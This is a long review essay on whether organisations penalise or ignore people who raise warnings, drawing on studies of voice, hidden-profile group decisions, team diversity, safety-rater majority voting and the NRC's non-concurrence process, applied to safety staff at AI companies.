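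Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people who thought of a near miss as a disaster that did not occur became complacent, while those who thought of it as a disaster that almost happened were more willing to take precautions. The study used hazards such as hurricanes and a storm that threatens an oil rig. A tester who finds that a model came within one step of giving a user working instructions for an attack would therefore do better to describe that step than to report that the safeguards held.

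These experiments support part of Repenning and Sterman's explanation of why prevention earns no credit, because evaluators rewarded managers who took a risk and were lucky. They don't test the other part, because participants never rated the colleague who had asked for an investigation. Researchers could easily test it by telling some participants that the manager did as she asked and others that he ignored her and was lucky, then asking both groups whether she deserves promotion.

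### The same words from different speakers

McClean, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Consequences of Voice*, tested whether speaking up earns men and women the same status. They followed teams of military cadets, then ran an experiment in which participants listened to a recorded sales team meeting. One team member, called Eric or Erica, either offered ideas for improvement or pointed out problems, with the same script for both names. Eric gained status by offering ideas, and participants were more likely to see him as a leader. Erica gained little from offering the same ideas. Pointing out problems didn't raise the status of either.

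For safety staff, the result about reporting problems may matter more than the result about sex. A man on a safety team who mostly reports faults would not get the benefit that Eric got, so he would be at a disadvantage relative to colleagues whose job is to propose new features. A woman who switched from reporting faults to proposing fixes would gain less than a man who did the same.

Burris's bookshop experiment also showed some sign of a gap between men and women. ExpertFile's *Ethan Burris* quotes a New York Times article which reported that team leaders saw women who challenged the old system as less loyal and were less likely to act on their suggestions, even if the whole team knew that one member had unique information. But the experiment had 51 teams, so the number of informed women can't have been much more than a few dozen. I would want to see the result in a larger experiment before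 relying on it.

 

Rank matters as well as sex. Nextgov also describes a 1950s experiment with Navy bomber crews in which 94% of a group accepted the correct answer when the pilot knew it, but only 63% did when the gunner knew it.

The most detailed evidence on minority background concerns advocacy for diversity. Hekman, Johnson and colleagues (2017) first studied 350 senior leaders in 26 industries. Peers reported how much each leader promoted racial and gender balance, and bosses rated the leader's performance. For each extra point on the peers' scale, bosses rated women 0.40 points lower and non-White leaders 0.59 points lower, while they rated men and White leaders slightly higher. Only about 35 of the leaders, a tenth of the sample, were non-White, so the result for them is based on a small group. The researchers also acknowledged another possible explanation, that weak leaders might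 promote diversity to protect themselves.

They therefore ran an experiment with 307 employed adults in the United States. Each participant read that a four-person team was split between two equally qualified candidates for senior vice president, and saw a photograph of the hiring manager who made the final choice. In one version, the manager chose a White man because of his test scores. In the other, the manager chose a woman or a non-White man, citing test scores and the balance of the leadership team. Participants rated the manager's performance out of five.

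| Manager in the photograph | Chose the White man | Advocated diversity | Drop in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 3.76 | 3.75 | 0.01 |
| Female | 3.96 | 3.65 | 0.42 |
| White | 3.77 | 3.73 | 0.05 |
| Non-White | 4.10 | 3.61 | 0.55 |

Female and non-White managers who did not advocate diversity received the highest ratings in the experiment. A general double standard against them does not easily explain this result. Suspicion of their motives, as in Morris's model, explains it better, because participants may have thought that a woman who chose another woman was favouring her own group. Pilot studies provide some evidence against this explanation, since White women received a similar penalty when they advocated for an African American or Asian American man.

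The published figures also conflict with the experiment's design, which called for some of the managers shown to be White men. Women made up 67% of the managers and non-White people 70%, and the correlation between the two was −0.46. With those percentages, the correlation can be that low only if there were practically no White men. Either the table is wrong, or every "male" manager in the comparison was non-White and every "White" manager was a woman. If the table is right, the experiment can't show that White men escape the penalty. The result for women is also fragile. Calculated from the averages alone, the extra drop for women is only about 1.4 times its standard error, and it becomes significant only in an analysis that also adjusts for race and the participants' own characteristics.

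HuffPost reported another experiment by Hekman's team, in which 395 students watched actors play human-resources professionals who argued for a candidate. The students reacted negatively when women and minority actors pushed for diversity. This result makes the pattern more credible, but it comes from the same team. Also, the managers in the 307-person experiment were not dissenters in the usual sense, since they had the final say and opened their announcement with "Enough discussion."

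The closest parallel in safety work would be a specialist who warns that a model harms people like her, such as a Nigerian researcher who reports that it gives worse medical advice in Yoruba. Colleagues might treat the warning as advocacy for her group, even though her background enabled her to find the fault. Hekman and colleagues' results make this worth testing but don't establish that it happens.

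In three experiments reported in *The Paradox of Meritocracy in Organizations* (Castilla and Benard, 2010), 445 people with managerial experience recommended bonuses, promotions and dismissals for fictional employees. When the company described itself as rewarding merit, participants gave a man a larger bonus than an equally rated woman, by about $46 in the first experiment. They did not favour the man when merit was not among the company's stated values. Castilla and Benard suggest that people who believe their organisation is fair may watch their own judgement less closely. AI companies that pride themselves on following the best argument could be open to the same mistake, though none of the fictional employees had objected to anything.

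*The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, by Acar, Gai and colleagues, describes a 2025 experiment in which 1,026 engineers at a technology company reviewed the same piece of code. Reviewers who believed that the author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower on average. The penalty was 13% for women and 6% for men. The reviewers were reacting to a working method rather than to dissent, but the experiment shows that engineers can judge a person differently even when the technical work is identical.

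### Experiments that found little bias, or the reverse

The best evidence against a general penalty for women comes from hiring. *On the Trajectory of Discrimination* (Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues, 2023) combined 85 field experiments, run from 1976 to 2020, in which researchers sent employers more than 360,000 applications from fictional men and women. Employers initially favoured men for traditionally male jobs and for jobs with a mix of men and women, but from 2009 that bias disappeared and, if anything, slightly reversed. Bias against men who applied for traditionally female jobs stayed about the same throughout.

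Schaerer and colleagues also asked 312 scientists and 499 members of the public to predict the results. Both groups expected the bias against women to have declined but overestimated how much remained. People who read only the best-known experiments, many of which are old or small, could easily overestimate it too.

Moss-Racusin and colleagues (2012) sent 127 science professors the same application for a laboratory manager job, under the name John or Jennifer. The professors rated John as more competent and proposed a salary of about $30,200 for him and $26,500 for her. When Honeycutt, Jussim and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger sample, professors slightly preferred the woman. Williams and Ceci (2015) asked 873 professors about applicants for permanent academic posts in four fields, and the professors preferred women over equally qualified men by about two to one. The applicants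 in that study were all outstanding. Professors who suspected its purpose may also have wanted to appear fair, but the same suspicion could have affected the experiments that found bias against women.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to large American employers, which replied to men and women at almost the same rate on average. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women, so a small average difference can result from opposite biases at individual companies. Applicants with distinctively Black names were about 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back than those with distinctively White names.

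These experiments measure whether an employer calls back an applicant who has not yet disagreed with anyone. They are therefore strong evidence against assuming that any woman on a safety team starts at a disadvantage, but weak evidence about what happens to her after she opposes a launch. Evaluators may well treat men and women alike until one of them objects. The figures from Hekman and colleagues and from McClean and colleagues fit this pattern, but chance also easily produces such patterns in small samples, especially if researchers can look for them in several places.

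### Whether the results apply to AI companies

None of the experiments asked AI managers to rate safety staff. The evidence that evaluators rate challengers lower comes mainly from students and working adults, in studies set in restaurants, shops and sales teams. Hekman and colleagues' field study at least suggests that seniority and high pay don't remove such patterns, and the code experiment suggests the same about technical training.

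A more important difference is that the company pays safety staff to find faults. A manager may feel less threatened by a list of dangers he asked for than by an unrequested attack on his plan. But he may also see any safety tester as a habitual objector and give her less attention than he would give a product engineer with the same concern. An experiment could separate these reactions by showing all evaluators the same warning and changing only the author's job title.

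Higher stakes could also make the effect larger or smaller. An executive who accepts a warning may miss a release date he has promised to investors, which would make him less receptive than a student who loses nothing by adopting the better supply plan for an imaginary bookshop. But the executive also has more to lose if the warning is true, and he knows more about the person who raised it than a student learns from a one-page description. Both could make him more receptive.

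A manager who works with someone for years can correct a bad first impression if he finds out whether her warnings were right, but in safety work he often doesn't find out. If he thinks less of a tester after her first objection, he may give her less important work and then have no chance to learn that he was wrong. The Notre Dame experiment, the only one here that used existing relationships, gives little reason to expect that familiarity solves the problem.

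Even a moderate penalty for objecting would matter at a company that expects a certain share of staff to receive each rating. Suppose managers' opinions of their staff follow a bell curve, and the company gives the top rating to the best 20% and one of the two lowest ratings to the bottom 10%, as Meta expects to. If objecting lowered an employee's standing by 0.2 standard deviations, her chance of a top rating would fall from 20% to 15%, and her chance of a low one would rise from 10% to 14%. With a drop of 0.4, which is close to the drop for women in Hekman and colleagues' experiment, those chances would be 11% and 19%. Most objectors would still receive the same middle rating as most of their colleagues.

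An AI company could measure this effect by asking its own managers to rate the authors of memos, some arguing for launching a model and some for waiting. The memos would have equally strong evidence and carry randomly assigned names. If each manager read one memo, the company would need about 350 managers to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.3 standard deviations between the ratings of people who supported a launch and people who opposed it. To detect whether that gap was 0.3 standard deviations larger for women than for men, it would need about 1,400. Few AI companies have that many managers, but each manager could read several memos, or several companies could run the experiment together.

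## Group experiments and the make-up of safety teams

A company can fail to use a warning even if every manager fairly rates the person who gave it. Launch decisions usually involve several people, and a fact that only one of them knows often doesn't affect the decision. Psychologists have studied this since the 1980s with group tasks called hidden profiles, in which the deciding facts are divided among the members.

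### How a group misses what its members know

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) describes a simple case in which three people choose between two options, with seven reasons for one and four for the other. The table uses these numbers for an imaginary launch in which all the reasons are equally strong.

| | Reasons everyone knows | Reasons only this person knows | Balance this person sees |
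|---|---|---|---|
| Product manager | 4 for launching, 1 for waiting | 2 for waiting | 4 to 3 for launching |
| Engineer | the same 5 | 2 others for waiting | 4 to 3 for launching |
| Safety tester | the same 5 | 2 others for waiting | 4 to 3 for launching |
| All three together | 4 for launching, 1 for waiting | 6 for waiting | 7 to 4 for waiting |

All three, including the tester, arrive in favour of launching, so an immediate vote would be unanimous. They can discover their mistake only by talking, and Stasser and Titus give two reasons why talking may not help.

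One reason is that a fact is more likely to come up if more people know it. Suppose each person has a 30% chance of mentioning each fact they know. A fact that all three know then has a 66% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. Together the members know four reasons for launching and seven for waiting, but on average the group would hear 2.6 reasons for launching and 2.5 for waiting. The other reason is that people tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer. If this tendency cut each person's chance of mentioning a reason for waiting to 20%, the group would hear 2.6 reasons for launching and 1.7 for waiting, even though nobody had dismissed a colleague or resented bad news.

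Stasser and Titus tested the idea on students who met in groups of four to choose between three fictional candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four of both. In some groups, every member read everything. In the others, each member read only two of A's good points but all four of his bad ones, although the group together had all the information. Stasser and Titus warned all the students that other group members might know things they didn't.

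Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with divided information. Discussion didn't correct the students' first impressions, since a slightly smaller share of those in the divided groups privately preferred A after the meeting than before it. Afterwards they remembered more of the winner's good points than before, but not noticeably more of his faults.

The seven divided groups that chose A all included at least two people who preferred him from the start. Across the whole experiment, 25 groups began with three members favoring one candidate and the fourth favoring another, and the fourth member's candidate never won. Some of these groups were fully informed and their majorities were probably right, so the count doesn't show that 25 correct dissenters lost. But it does suggest that a second supporter matters a great deal, and that a company puts its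 safety staff at a disadvantage when it sends only one of them to a launch meeting.

The basic result has held up. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies and found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when information was divided among members. The figure is probably an odds ratio, because a ratio of probabilities would mean that at most 12.5% of groups with divided information succeeded, fewer than in the original experiment. An odds ratio of eight would mean that if 83% of fully informed groups succeed, about 38% of groups with divided information do.

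Incentives and better record-keeping don't seem to be enough to solve the problem. Students choosing an imaginary president have little reason to try hard, but *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* reports that groups still chose the worse option most of the time when they had money at stake and wanted the same thing from the choice. In an experiment in Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, people received misleading partial information, then read a transcript of a discussion in which all the facts came out. Most still missed the right answer. They seem to have judged each new fact by whether it fitted the opinion they had already formed. An executive who has decided to launch could therefore read a tester's whole report and still give it too little weight, whoever wrote it.

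### What one disagreement is worth

Stasser and Titus expected groups to do better if their members disagreed at the start, but found no such benefit. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues tested the idea again with a better design in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006). Groups of three students chose a pilot for an airline from four candidates, one of whom was clearly the best given all the information. Each student first studied part of the information and privately named a favourite. The researchers then used those answers to form groups whose members agreed or disagreed, so the disagreement was sincere, unlike that of an appointed devil's advocate.

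| Group before discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Everyone had all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

The second row is the most interesting for safety work because a person who objects for a mistaken reason can still make the group more accurate. The others have to explain their views, which brings out facts. Groups with some disagreement talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available facts, while groups that agreed talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. In one group that agreed, the members compared preferences and stopped without mentioning any facts. Accuracy did not differ between groups where one person disagreed with the other two and groups where all three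 disagreed with one another.

However, the benefit of mistaken dissent is the weaker of the two findings. The gap between 7% and 26% only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.044), and a common correction for small samples raises the p-value to about 0.09. The statistical evidence for the gap between 26% and 62% is much stronger, but the researchers couldn't assign people at random to prefer the best candidate, so the students who saw his merits from partial information may also have been sharper or more persuasive.

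A correct dissenter did far better here than the lone members in Stasser and Titus's groups. She faced two opponents instead of three, and the experimenters told everyone that one candidate was clearly the best and that the group's task was to find him. The decision also had to be unanimous, so the others couldn't outvote her. A tester at an AI company usually has none of these advantages. Nobody tells executives that the evidence contains a correct answer, and they can launch without her consent.

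Outside the laboratory, the value of dissent depends on whether dissenters have any say. *Minority dissent and team innovation* (De Dreu and West, 2001) surveyed self-managed teams and then teams that combined several specialisms. In both studies, teams with more minority dissent produced more innovations, but only if members took a large part in the team's decisions. A safety researcher who can post objections on an internal forum but has no part in the launch decision is closer to the teams in which dissent made no difference. However, the surveys covered existing teams, and innovative teams may simply attract people who argue. The studies also looked at innovations, which are things a team adds, whereas testers often want the company to leave something out.

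Evidence from the top of companies suggests the opposite. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* combines 78 articles on disagreement among senior managers about strategy and concludes that it harms their organisations. Some of that may be reverse causation, because executives at a failing company have more to disagree about. Both findings could also be true. Disagreement can help people answer a factual question correctly, such as whether a model will help someone break into a network, and still do harm when the same people have to agree on a direction and stick to it. Executives who have learned that division among themselves is harmful may wrongly apply that lesson to a tester's warning.

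### Whether varied backgrounds help

If groups benefit from members who know different things, we might expect people with different backgrounds to make better decisions together. The best available test of this is *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024), a registered report, which means that the journal reviewed the plan before anyone knew the results. It combines 2,638 correlations from 615 reports, which the researchers found by searching in 13 languages.

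A correlation of 0 would mean that diversity doesn't help predict performance, and 1 would mean that it predicts performance perfectly. The last column shows each correlation as the chance that a team with above-average diversity also performs above average, assuming diversity and performance both follow a bell curve.

| Type of diversity | Average correlation with performance | Chance of above-average performance |
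|---|---|---|
| Demographic (mostly sex and age) | 0.014 | 50.4% |
| Cognitive (mostly level and subject of education) | 0.020 | 50.6% |
| Job-related (mostly tenure and function) | 0.042 | 51.3% |
| All types together | 0.024 | 50.8% |

These effects are tiny, and the estimate for demographic diversity may be too high, because Wallrich and colleagues found signs that studies with significant negative results for it were less likely to be published. The correlation was somewhat larger in research and development teams, at 0.058, and on tasks that called for creativity. Research and development teams are probably the closest match to safety teams, but a company would still need more than 2,000 of them to detect the effect reliably.

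Although the average correlation between diversity and performance is near zero, Wallrich and colleagues estimate that 80% of the underlying correlations lie between about −0.17 and 0.22. Diversity therefore goes with noticeably worse performance in some settings and noticeably better performance in others. The researchers had little success in explaining why settings differ. One plausible explanation is that people feel safer speaking up in some settings than in others, but too few of the studies reported this for the researchers to test it.

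The hidden-profile experiments suggest why the average is so small. A group benefits when a member knows something the others don't and brings it into the discussion. Sex, age and even degree subject only roughly indicate whether someone has such knowledge, and they indicate almost nothing about whether she will share it. A woman and a man who took the same machine-learning course and read the same papers may know nearly the same things about a model. A Yoruba speaker on a team testing medical advice in Yoruba knows something her colleagues can't easily find out, but a meta-analysis that records only the team's ethnic mix will not measure that knowledge. Nearly half the studies were of management teams, and none measured how often a team overlooked a danger.

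Wallrich and colleagues conclude that promises of better performance may not be the strongest argument for diversity programmes. They add that this doesn't change the moral and legal case for equal opportunity.

### Who works in AI safety, and what they believe

Few surveys measure the make-up of safety staff, and public data on their employers' workforces has become scarcer. Wired reported in 2025 that Google and Meta had stopped publishing their workforce diversity reports. But those reports covered whole companies, so they could not have shown whether a safety team resembled the rest of the organisation.

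In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, not all of them in safety. While 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources or protection from being switched off. The experts who worried least were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may seek them out. In both cases, a safety researcher can't assume that engineers in a launch meeting know the concepts her warning depends on. She is in much the same position as the member of a hidden-profile group who holds the missing fact.

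AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed more than 100 alignment researchers in 2024. Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. The respondents were overwhelmingly male, and few thought current research was on course to solve alignment before AI matched general human abilities. They volunteered, so the sample may not represent the field, and it is weak evidence about people who work on abuse or content policy.

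In two older surveys, both from 2021, people working on AI risk disagreed about the size and nature of the danger. Rob Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, including staff at OpenAI and DeepMind, and 44 replied. The median estimate was a 30% chance that the future would be drastically worse because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Answers ranged from close to zero to close to certainty. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked a similar group which kinds of catastrophe were most likely, and their 75 respondents disagreed considerably.

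These results predate ChatGPT, and opinions have surely changed since. They are still evidence against the idea that safety researchers all think alike. Two people who put the chance of disaster at 2% and 80% would disagree about most launches. But the main criticism of the field is that its researchers share the same background, reading and sense of which questions matter, and people can share all of these while disagreeing about a probability.

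### Is the field too narrow?

In the 2023 *Science* editorial *AI safety on whose terms?*, Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who had led the White House science office, argued that technical fixes alone can't make AI safe because it harms people through institutions and social conditions as well as technical faults. They also argued that no group of experts, least of all technologists on their own, should decide which risks count. This is partly because people who live with a system learn things its designers don't, but the argument also concerns who has the right to decide, and would stand even if the technologists knew everything.

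In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) trace the field's founding ideas to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good, and to longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. They examined web forums and careers advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. In their account, recruitment and research reinforce each other. Newcomers learn from the community which problems are important, work on them, and win recognition from people who already thought those problems important.

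If Ahmed and colleagues are right, safety researchers share much of what they know, and their discussions will tend to return to it. A warning based on other knowledge, such as labour law or experience of domestic abuse, would then have to compete for the safety team's attention before any executive heard it. But they did not compare AI safety with another young field. Most disciplines recruit through teachers who think their own problems are important, and researchers who had to argue about first principles every week would get little done. The study also doesn't measure whether the community's conclusions are less accurate than anyone else's.

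Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed the research literature in *AI safety for everyone* and found a great deal of work on practical problems with current systems. They objected to treating AI safety as mainly about human extinction, arguing that this puts off researchers who care about safety but approach it differently, and makes people who doubt the extinction scenarios resist safety measures in general. The breadth of the research they found partly answers the charge that the field is narrow. Their review also suggests that a manager who thinks safety staff are preoccupied with extinction may discount an ordinary report about a faulty filter, because he hears it as part of a doctrine he doesn't accept.

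People in the field have mostly responded to a different criticism, that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Erich Grunewald (2023), a researcher in AI governance, looked at policy, funding and public interest and argued that it probably had not. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists from outside the field, tested the same claim in three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Participants who read about existential risk became more worried about it but remained just as worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence about the public, but not about how a company divides a fixed safety budget between the two, where more money for one means less for the other.

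Hiring a social scientist onto the safety team answers critics who say the team is narrow. The hidden-profile experiments suggest including the social scientist in the launch meeting as well. If only the head of the team attends, the group that decides is no more varied than before, and it learns what the social scientist knows only through a colleague's summary.

### Majority votes on what is unsafe

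Some safety staff never meet the decision-makers. Companies pay raters, often contractors, to mark a chatbot's replies as safe or unsafe, and use the labels to train filters and measure progress. Several raters usually judge the same reply, and the company often keeps only the majority's answer.

A majority vote can go wrong for the same reason a meeting can be uninformative. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* describes three people who all know the same two pieces of evidence against a suspect, while each also knows a different piece in his favour. Each person has more evidence against him than for him and votes guilty, although together they have three pieces in his favour and two against. Raters who work alone have no chance to discover when their combined evidence points the other way.

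A majority vote can also miss harms that only some raters recognise. Suppose a reply contains an insult that one group of people usually notices and others usually miss. Four raters from outside that group each flag it with a probability of 0.2, and a fifth, from inside it, flags it with a probability of 0.8. The majority marks the reply unsafe only if at least three of the five flag it. If the fifth rater does, at least two of the other four must join her, which happens 18% of the time. If she doesn't, at least three of them must flag it, which happens 3% of the time. The overall chance is 0.8 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 0.03, or about 15%. If all five raters came from her group, it would be 94%.

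Hiring more raters in the same proportions makes this worse, because a larger panel measures the majority's opinion more precisely, and the majority thinks the reply is fine. With 20 raters from outside the group and five from inside it, the chance that a majority flags the reply falls to about 1.5%.

The company could require fewer flags, but this would cause more false alarms. The last column shows how often a harmless reply would set off a false alarm if each rater, from either group, had a 5% chance of flagging it by mistake.

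| Flags needed to mark a reply unsafe | Catches the insult | Wrongly marks a harmless reply |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 15% | 0.1% |
| 2 of 5 | 51% | 2.3% |
| 1 of 5 | 92% | 23% |

The fifth rater's judgement can disappear even if no manager is prejudiced, and she may also lose her job. Companies that buy labels need to weed out careless raters, and an easy way is to count how often each rater disagrees with the final label. On replies like this one, she would disagree with it 66% of the time, while each of the others would disagree 19% of the time. This check would remove the only person on the panel who reliably saw the problem.

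Nobody can tell from a single panel of five raters whether the one who disagrees is careless or perceptive. Finding out takes many raters from each group. For the DICES dataset, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had many raters judge conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In one part, 123 raters in the United States each judged the same 350 conversations. In another, raters in the United States and India judged 990 conversations, with about 60 to 70 ratings for each. The researchers recorded the raters' sex, age group and ethnicity and published every individual rating, so anyone can check whether a disagreement follows group lines or looks like noise.

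Such data can't show which group is right. If older raters flag a joke that younger ones pass, the older raters may have noticed a harm or may just dislike the joke, and the company still has to decide whose reaction counts. That decision is harder for products it sells worldwide. In *D3CODE* (2024), Davani, Díaz and colleagues asked more than 4,000 people in 21 countries to judge about 4,500 sentences for offensiveness. The judgments differed substantially between regions, and the differences were related to the raters' moral values.

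Keeping raters' disagreement doesn't seem to make models less accurate. In an earlier study, *Dealing with Disagreements* (2022), Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran trained models to predict each rater's label separately, then combined the predictions. On seven classification tasks, these models did as well as or better than models trained on the majority label.

Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) used a similar method in *Jury Learning* to let developers choose whose judgement counts. A developer specifies the make-up of a jury, such as how many members come from the group a comment is about, and the system predicts how that jury would vote. When practitioners chose their own juries, 14% of the classifications changed. In an ordinary majority vote, the make-up of the jury depends on who happened to take the labelling work.

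## Personnel and whistleblower records from other fields

Personnel files, scientists' careers and whistleblower cases can show whether a worse rating or a dismissal follows an objection. But the people in these records chose whether to object, and those who did may already have differed from their colleagues. Few of the records include a comparison group.

None of the records covers safety staff at AI companies. The closest match is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which employs engineers to find dangers and gives them formal ways to object to their managers' decisions.

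### Suggestions, warnings and performance ratings

Employees who speak up tend to get better ratings. *A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms* (Chamberlin, Newton and LePine, 2017) found a moderate positive association between speaking up, which researchers call voice, and job performance. Promotive voice (suggesting improvements) was associated with better performance, and prohibitive voice (raising concerns about harmful practices) with worse.

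This fits the recorded sales meeting described earlier, in which a man gained status by offering ideas but not by pointing out problems. It is less relevant to Burris's experiments, which compared challenging voice with supportive voice.

The correlation doesn't show that managers penalise warnings. An employee in a badly run department has more to warn about and also finds it harder to do her job well, so warnings and low ratings could go together even under a fair manager. Similarly, people who make suggestions may get good ratings because good workers make more suggestions. The association between voice in general and performance was no longer significant once Chamberlin and colleagues controlled for how well people did their main tasks and how much they helped out at work.

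Most employees in such studies have a job other than raising concerns, so a bank clerk who spends an hour warning about a form has served fewer customers. Warning about a model is part of the job for a tester at an AI company, which should soften the negative association if her manager sees it that way. She could also attach a proposed fix to each warning. That works for a fault in a filter, but less well when she advises waiting and there is nothing yet to fix.

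### Who gets credit for speaking up

*Who Gets Credit for Input?* (Howell, Harrison and colleagues, 2015) compared how much 693 employees in 89 credit union units reported speaking up with how much their supervisors recognised. Among employees who reported speaking up equally often, supervisors gave more credit to those from the ethnic majority, those who worked full time and those central to the unit's informal networks. Lower-status employees couldn't close the gap by speaking up more. Supervisors' recognition also helped predict employees' performance evaluations a year later.

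Part of this has innocent explanations. A supervisor may be away on the day a part-timer speaks up, and employees may differ in what they count as speaking up. These explain the result for ethnicity less easily. The study mostly concerns credit for constructive input, though. Being remembered for a warning may hurt a tester as well as help her, if managers mark people down for warnings.

Correll, Weisshaar and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Black Box of Organizational Life*, coded the language managers at a large American technology company used in performance reviews and compared it with the ratings. Being described as taking charge was associated with the highest ratings for men, but women did not get the same benefit from it. A tester who insists on stopping a launch could well strike her manager as taking charge. However, the reviews contain only the managers' descriptions, so nobody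 can check whether the men and women behaved alike.

*"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap*, by Benson, Li and Shue, uses records on about 30,000 management-track employees at a large retail chain, where managers rated both current performance and future potential. Women received higher performance ratings than men but lower potential ratings, and the difference in potential ratings accounted for 30% to 50% of the gap in promotions.

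Women went on to perform better than men with the same potential rating, so the managers had underestimated the women's potential relative to the men's. Even women who had outperformed the earlier forecast got low potential ratings the next time. Foschi and colleagues' experiments suggest one reason. Participants were more likely to apply a double standard to a broad question than to a specific one, and "How much potential does she have?" is a very broad question.

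The retail study is good evidence that evaluators can underrate a group for years while holding data that would correct their ratings. But it doesn't distinguish women who objected from women who agreed, so it doesn't show how evaluators treat dissent.

### New ideas in science

Safety researchers also need colleagues to take up their ideas. Hofstra, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020) examined the dissertations of about 1.2 million people who earned US doctorates from 1977 to 2015 in *The Diversity–Innovation Paradox in Science*. They counted a dissertation as novel if it was the first to link two scientific concepts, and measured uptake by how often later dissertations used the same link.

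Students whose sex or ethnicity was under-represented in their field introduced more new links between concepts than majority students, but other scholars took up those links less often. This was partly because under-represented students more often linked distant concepts, and such links spread less whoever proposes them. Low uptake might also mean some of the ideas weren't very good.

A second result is harder to explain this way. Even when other scholars took up their new links equally often, under-represented students were less likely to go on to successful research careers. The comparison controls for whether a student's ideas had proved useful to anyone, which is roughly what a fair hiring committee would want to know, though some students may have preferred other work.

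A novel dissertation is more like the work of a social scientist on a safety team who connects a model's behaviour with, say, research on domestic abuse than like an objection to a launch. Her colleagues may find the connection hard to use because it is far from what they know, even if they have no view about her. She then has less to show at her next review.

### How staff object at the nuclear regulator

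Before the NRC issues an important document, a chain of staff and managers must agree to it, which the agency calls concurring. An employee who disagrees can file a non-concurrence. The NRC used interim rules for this procedure from November 2006 until it approved a final directive (NRC, 2014).

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* (2010) describes three steps for handling an employee's disagreement with a draft document. The employee sets out her concerns on a form and gives it to her supervisor, who adds comments. The form then goes to the document's sponsor, the manager responsible for the draft, who consults the people involved and records what the agency has done about the concerns. Finally, the signing official reads the whole file and either signs the document or sends it back for more work. The form becomes an official record, and the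 agency consults the employee on whether to make it public. She may ask to have her name removed from the list of people who agreed to the document.

Staff can use a second procedure, the differing professional opinion, to challenge a position the agency has already adopted. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chillin' at the NRC* explains that an employee can also use it if she isn't satisfied with the response to her non-concurrence.

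| | Non-concurrence | Differing professional opinion |
|---|---|---|
| What it challenges | A draft still awaiting approval | An established decision or position |
| Who can file | Employees with an official role in writing or reviewing the draft | Any employee or contractor |
| Who considers it | The draft's sponsor, then the official who signs it | An office director or regional administrator |

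At an AI company, the equivalent of a non-concurrence would be a tester's written objection that stays attached to the launch memo until the executive who approves the launch has read it. This would help because executives often know a concern only from someone else's summary. It would not help contractors, whom the non-concurrence rules exclude, or a researcher who spots a danger in a product that nobody asked her to review.

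The procedure also exposes the objector, because her immediate supervisor, who would normally rate her performance, writes his own opinion in a separate section of the form, as the NRC explains. The agency still aims to finish the document on its original schedule despite the objection. In the 2010 fiscal year, the whole differing-views programme had a budget of $3,000 and the equivalent of one and a half employees.

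The auditors interviewed 43 people who had taken part in non-concurrences, including 17 who had filed one. The auditors concluded that the process generally worked as intended, although 70% of interviewees misunderstood their rights or duties under it. For instance, some sponsors and signers didn't know that an objector could withdraw her name.

### What happened to the objectors' ratings

The NRC's rules forbid managers to hold a filed objection against an employee in her appraisal, even if the objection turns out to be wrong. Some employees who filed objections nevertheless told the auditors that their ratings had dropped as a result.

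A study of reprisal released in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) reports that auditors confirmed several instances in which the filer received a lower score in the next rating period. The auditors could not establish that the filing had caused the drop.

How much this means depends on how many people "several" refers to. Suppose that 15% of staff get a lower rating in any given year for ordinary reasons, and that 17 people file. Even if objecting makes no difference, there is about a 48% chance that three or more of the 17 will get a lower rating, and about a 3% chance that six or more will. Six cases would therefore be hard to explain by chance, but three would not.

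The agency's Office of Enforcement also surveyed filers, first about cases closed by the end of 2013 and then about cases from 2014 to 2016. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) gives figures from the first survey. Of those who had filed non-concurrences, 75% reported a poor performance review afterwards, 63% felt excluded from work activities, 25% thought they had missed out on promotion and 25% reported verbal abuse. Only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views.

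These percentages may come from very few people. Six, five and two people out of eight would give 75%, 63% and 25%, but no number out of eight gives 32%, and no single group of fewer than 50 could produce all of the percentages. So unless the survey was surprisingly large, different numbers of people answered different questions. Perhaps only the filers who had suffered some harm answered the question about harms. If 25 people took the survey and eight of them answered that question, the six with poor reviews would be 24% of all respondents, not 75%.

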